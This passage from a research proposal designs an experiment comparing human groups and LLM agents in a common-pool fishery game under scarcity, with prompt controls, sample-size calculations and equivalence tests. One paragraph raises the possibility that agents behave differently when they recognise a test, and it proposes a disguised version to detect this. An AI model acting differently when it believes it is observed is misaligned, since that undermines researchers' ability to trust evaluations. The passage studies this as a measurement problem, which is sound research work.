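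With the growth exponent of 5/9 used earlier, the group takes 50 percent of the pool each round at the social optimum and 80 percent at the Nash equilibrium, whatever the size of the pool. Slower regrowth doesn't change either figure if it shrinks every possible next pool by the same proportion.

Every group would first play a game with 420 tonnes and normal regrowth. The researchers would then reset the lake for a second game and assign each group a condition at random, so greedy groups would be no more likely than others to face scarcity. They would tell players what had changed and give them the new regrowth table.

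| Second game | Pool (tonnes) | Harvest per head at social optimum | Harvest per head at Nash equilibrium | Next pool after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 420 | 52.5 | 84 | 420 or 253 |
| Small pool | 280 | 35 | 56 | 335 or 202 |
| Regrowth 20% lower | 420 | 52.5 | 84 | 336 or 202 |
| Both | 280 | 35 | 56 | 268 or 161 |

The small pool and the slower regrowth are about equally severe, since each leaves about 20 percent fewer fish in the next round if the group takes its usual share. A player who catches the same number of fish out of habit takes a larger share of the small pool, but that player's share stays the same when only regrowth has slowed. If the share rises in the first round with slower regrowth, players have become less restrained.

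Researchers should report the harvest per head, the share of the pool $h$ that the group takes, and its position between the two benchmarks:

$$R = \frac{0.8-h}{0.8-0.5}.$$

$R$ is 1 at the social optimum, 0 at the Nash equilibrium and negative if the group takes more than that. Suppose each member of a group takes 60 tonnes from the pool of 420 and 48 from the pool of 280. The harvest per head is 20 percent lower in the smaller pool, but the group's share of the pool rises from 57 to 69 percent and $R$ falls from 0.76 to 0.38.

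Researchers could also count a run as surviving if the pool stays above 200 tonnes. A group at the social optimum would survive in all four conditions, and a group at the Nash equilibrium would fail in all four if the game lasted long enough. The game should continue if the pool falls to that level, because the threat of ending early would give selfish players a reason to conserve.

Half the groups in each condition could chat before every round. Half of the groups with chat, and half of those without, could spend points to fine one another, making sixteen conditions in total. People and agents would see the same record of past rounds and use the same text chat with the same length limit, since talking face to face would give people extra information from voices and expressions.

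*OGUMI* (Brandt, Kulesz and colleagues, 2017) describes free software that could run such a game. In a pilot with 72 people in Germany, the resource settled at a higher level when participants could talk. Researchers can replace the software's growth model, and its server accepts any program that can communicate with it, so agents could join the same way as people. But players can change their harvest at any moment, so response speed would matter, and researchers would need to adapt the software to rounds with simultaneous choices.

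Money is still a difference, since agents can't spend what they earn, so some human groups should play for points alone. If these unpaid groups respond to scarcity the same way as paid groups, the lack of payment is unlikely to explain a difference between people and agents.

### Controls for LLM agents

Researchers should run the game in three versions that state no goal, tell players to maximise their own points, or tell them to maximise the group's points. The group goal, which Huynh and colleagues did not test, would show whether any clear goal changes the harvest or only a selfish one. Some human groups should receive the same instructions as the LLM agents. Researchers should also compare two descriptions of the game with the same payoffs, a neutral one about units in a pool and one about food that a village needs to survive.

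Small details of the prompt need testing too. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a one-round common-pool game in which each player could take up to 30 tokens. The social optimum was about 11.5 tokens each and the Nash equilibrium about 18.4. When the prompt included a pre-filled harvest, the models became more likely on average to choose it, even when it was 26, which is above both benchmarks. Changing the wording could make the same model go from following the number to almost ignoring it.

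Similarly, deleting two hints about an equal split raised Qwen3-235B's average payment in the disaster game from 18.4 to 34.7 units. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Researchers should therefore leave out sample harvests and spread the runs across several rewordings.

Scripted partners can separate fear of what others will take from a direct response to scarcity. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a partner whose rule appears in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. In the proposed fishery, three scripted partners could each take 12.5 percent of the pool. A selfish player would take the maximum of 24 percent, while one who matched the others would take 12.5 percent. If players still took a larger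 share under scarcity, fear of what their partners might do couldn't be the reason.

The experiment should include groups that mix models and goals as well as groups of identical copies. In the disaster game, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six agents, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Researchers can check whether players understand regrowth by asking how many fish will be in the lake after each of several possible harvests. Asking during the game might change how people or agents play. With an agent, researchers can question a separate copy that has the same prompt and history. With people, they can ask half the groups before the game and half afterwards, then see whether the timing affected the harvests.

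The proposed game needs a second version. Its social optimum is to harvest half the pool, which is also the sustainable harvest in GovSim, so an agent could have learned that answer from its training data. Random play would also come close to the optimum. A player who chose at random between zero and the maximum would take about 12 percent of the pool on average, so four such players would take about 48 percent and look like excellent cooperators.

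An unfamiliar version of the game could describe heat in a shared reservoir and use a growth exponent of 8/9. The social optimum would then be to take 20 percent, and the Nash equilibrium would be to take 50 percent. Agents that always took half would look perfectly cooperative in the fishery but perfectly selfish in the reservoir. Asking whether a model recognises the game is not enough, because Bin Tareaf found that recognition did not predict behaviour.

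Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. People in a laboratory know they are in an experiment, so for a fair comparison researchers should tell the agents too. To predict what agents do in ordinary use, researchers should add a version that looks like routine work, such as scheduling jobs on a shared server. Afterwards, they can ask a separate copy of the agent what it thought the task was for. If harvests change when only the apparent purpose changes, results from the announced experiment may not carry over to ordinary use.

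### How many runs the experiment needs

The unit of analysis should be the run (one group's whole game), because group members share a pool and each round affects the next. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four agents play 24 rounds in each of ten runs per condition, which gives 960 sets of decisions per condition but only ten independent results. If decisions within a run had a correlation of 0.5, the 96 sets in each run would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

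Suppose survival falls from 75 percent of runs with a normal pool to 50 percent with a small one. With $p_1 = 0.75$, $p_2 = 0.5$ and their average $\bar p = 0.625$, the number of runs needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 58.$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the fall, at 80 percent. With ten runs per condition, the power is about 20 percent. With five runs, as Rehm had for each model, even a fall from five successes to two is not statistically significant.

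These 58 runs per condition would show whether scarcity affects one kind of player. Testing whether it affects people and agents differently requires more runs, because it compares two estimated effects, each with its own random error. Detecting a difference of 25 percentage points between those effects would take about twice as many runs per condition, or 116. For people, the normal-pool and small-pool conditions together would need 232 groups of four, or 928 participants.

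Agent runs are cheaper than human groups, so researchers could use more of them. If survival fell from 75 to 50 percent among people and stayed at 75 percent among agents, about 300 agent runs and 65 human groups per condition would be enough, and the number of people would drop to 520.

Testing whether chat changes the effect of scarcity differently in people and agents would double the number of conditions, from four to eight, and double the number of runs per condition again, to 232. The human half would need 3,712 people, more than took part in the French experiment in eleven cities. A sensible first study would therefore leave out chat and fines. Later studies could add them once it is clear how people and agents respond to scarcity alone.

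Repeating runs of one model with one prompt provides little evidence about other models or wordings. The runs may also vary little. Borah, for example, set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. Five nearly identical runs are weaker evidence than five groups of different people.

### How to show that two responses are equivalent

If a test finds no significant difference between people and agents, they may be alike, or the experiment may have been too small. To show that they are alike, researchers first have to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, called the equivalence margin. Bin Tareaf set the margins before the first run and counted a model as equivalent to people only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lay within the margins.

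Suppose the share of the pool that people harvest rises by 8 percentage points under scarcity and the agents' share rises by 6. The difference is 2 points. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −0.5 to 4.5 would show equivalence, while one from −2 to 6 would be inconclusive. An interval from 1 to 3 would show a real difference that is too small to matter. The margin also has to be smaller than the human response. With a margin of 10 points, agents that didn't respond to scarcity at all could count as equivalent to people whose share rose by 8.

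Showing equivalence in survival would take about 750 runs per condition, assuming a margin of 10 points and survival that falls from 75 to 50 percent in both people and agents. Showing equivalence in harvest shares would take fewer runs, about 137 per condition with a margin of 5 points, if the shares had a standard deviation of 10 points between groups. Measuring each group's change from its first game could reduce that number further.

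| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The share harvested rises with a small pool but not in the first round of slower regrowth | Players are partly keeping to their old harvests |
| The share also rises in the first round of slower regrowth | Scarcity makes players less restrained |
| The share stays the same, but fewer pools survive | The same behaviour does more damage when the resource is scarce |
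| People's share rises and the agents' does not | A simulation with these agents would miss a human rush to harvest |
| The agents' share rises and people's does not | A simulation would predict a rush that people don't show |
| The agents respond only with survival wording | The story matters to them more than the shortage |
| People's response disappears beside predictable partners and the agents' does not | Fear of others explains the human response but not the agents' |
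| The changes are equivalent, but agents vary much less or respond differently to partners | The agents may predict the average change, but not which groups will fail or how a new rule will work |
| The changes, the variety and the responses to partners are all equivalent, including in the unfamiliar version | The agents are a reasonable stand-in for these people in this kind of game |
| The confidence interval extends beyond the margin but includes zero | The experiment needs more runs |
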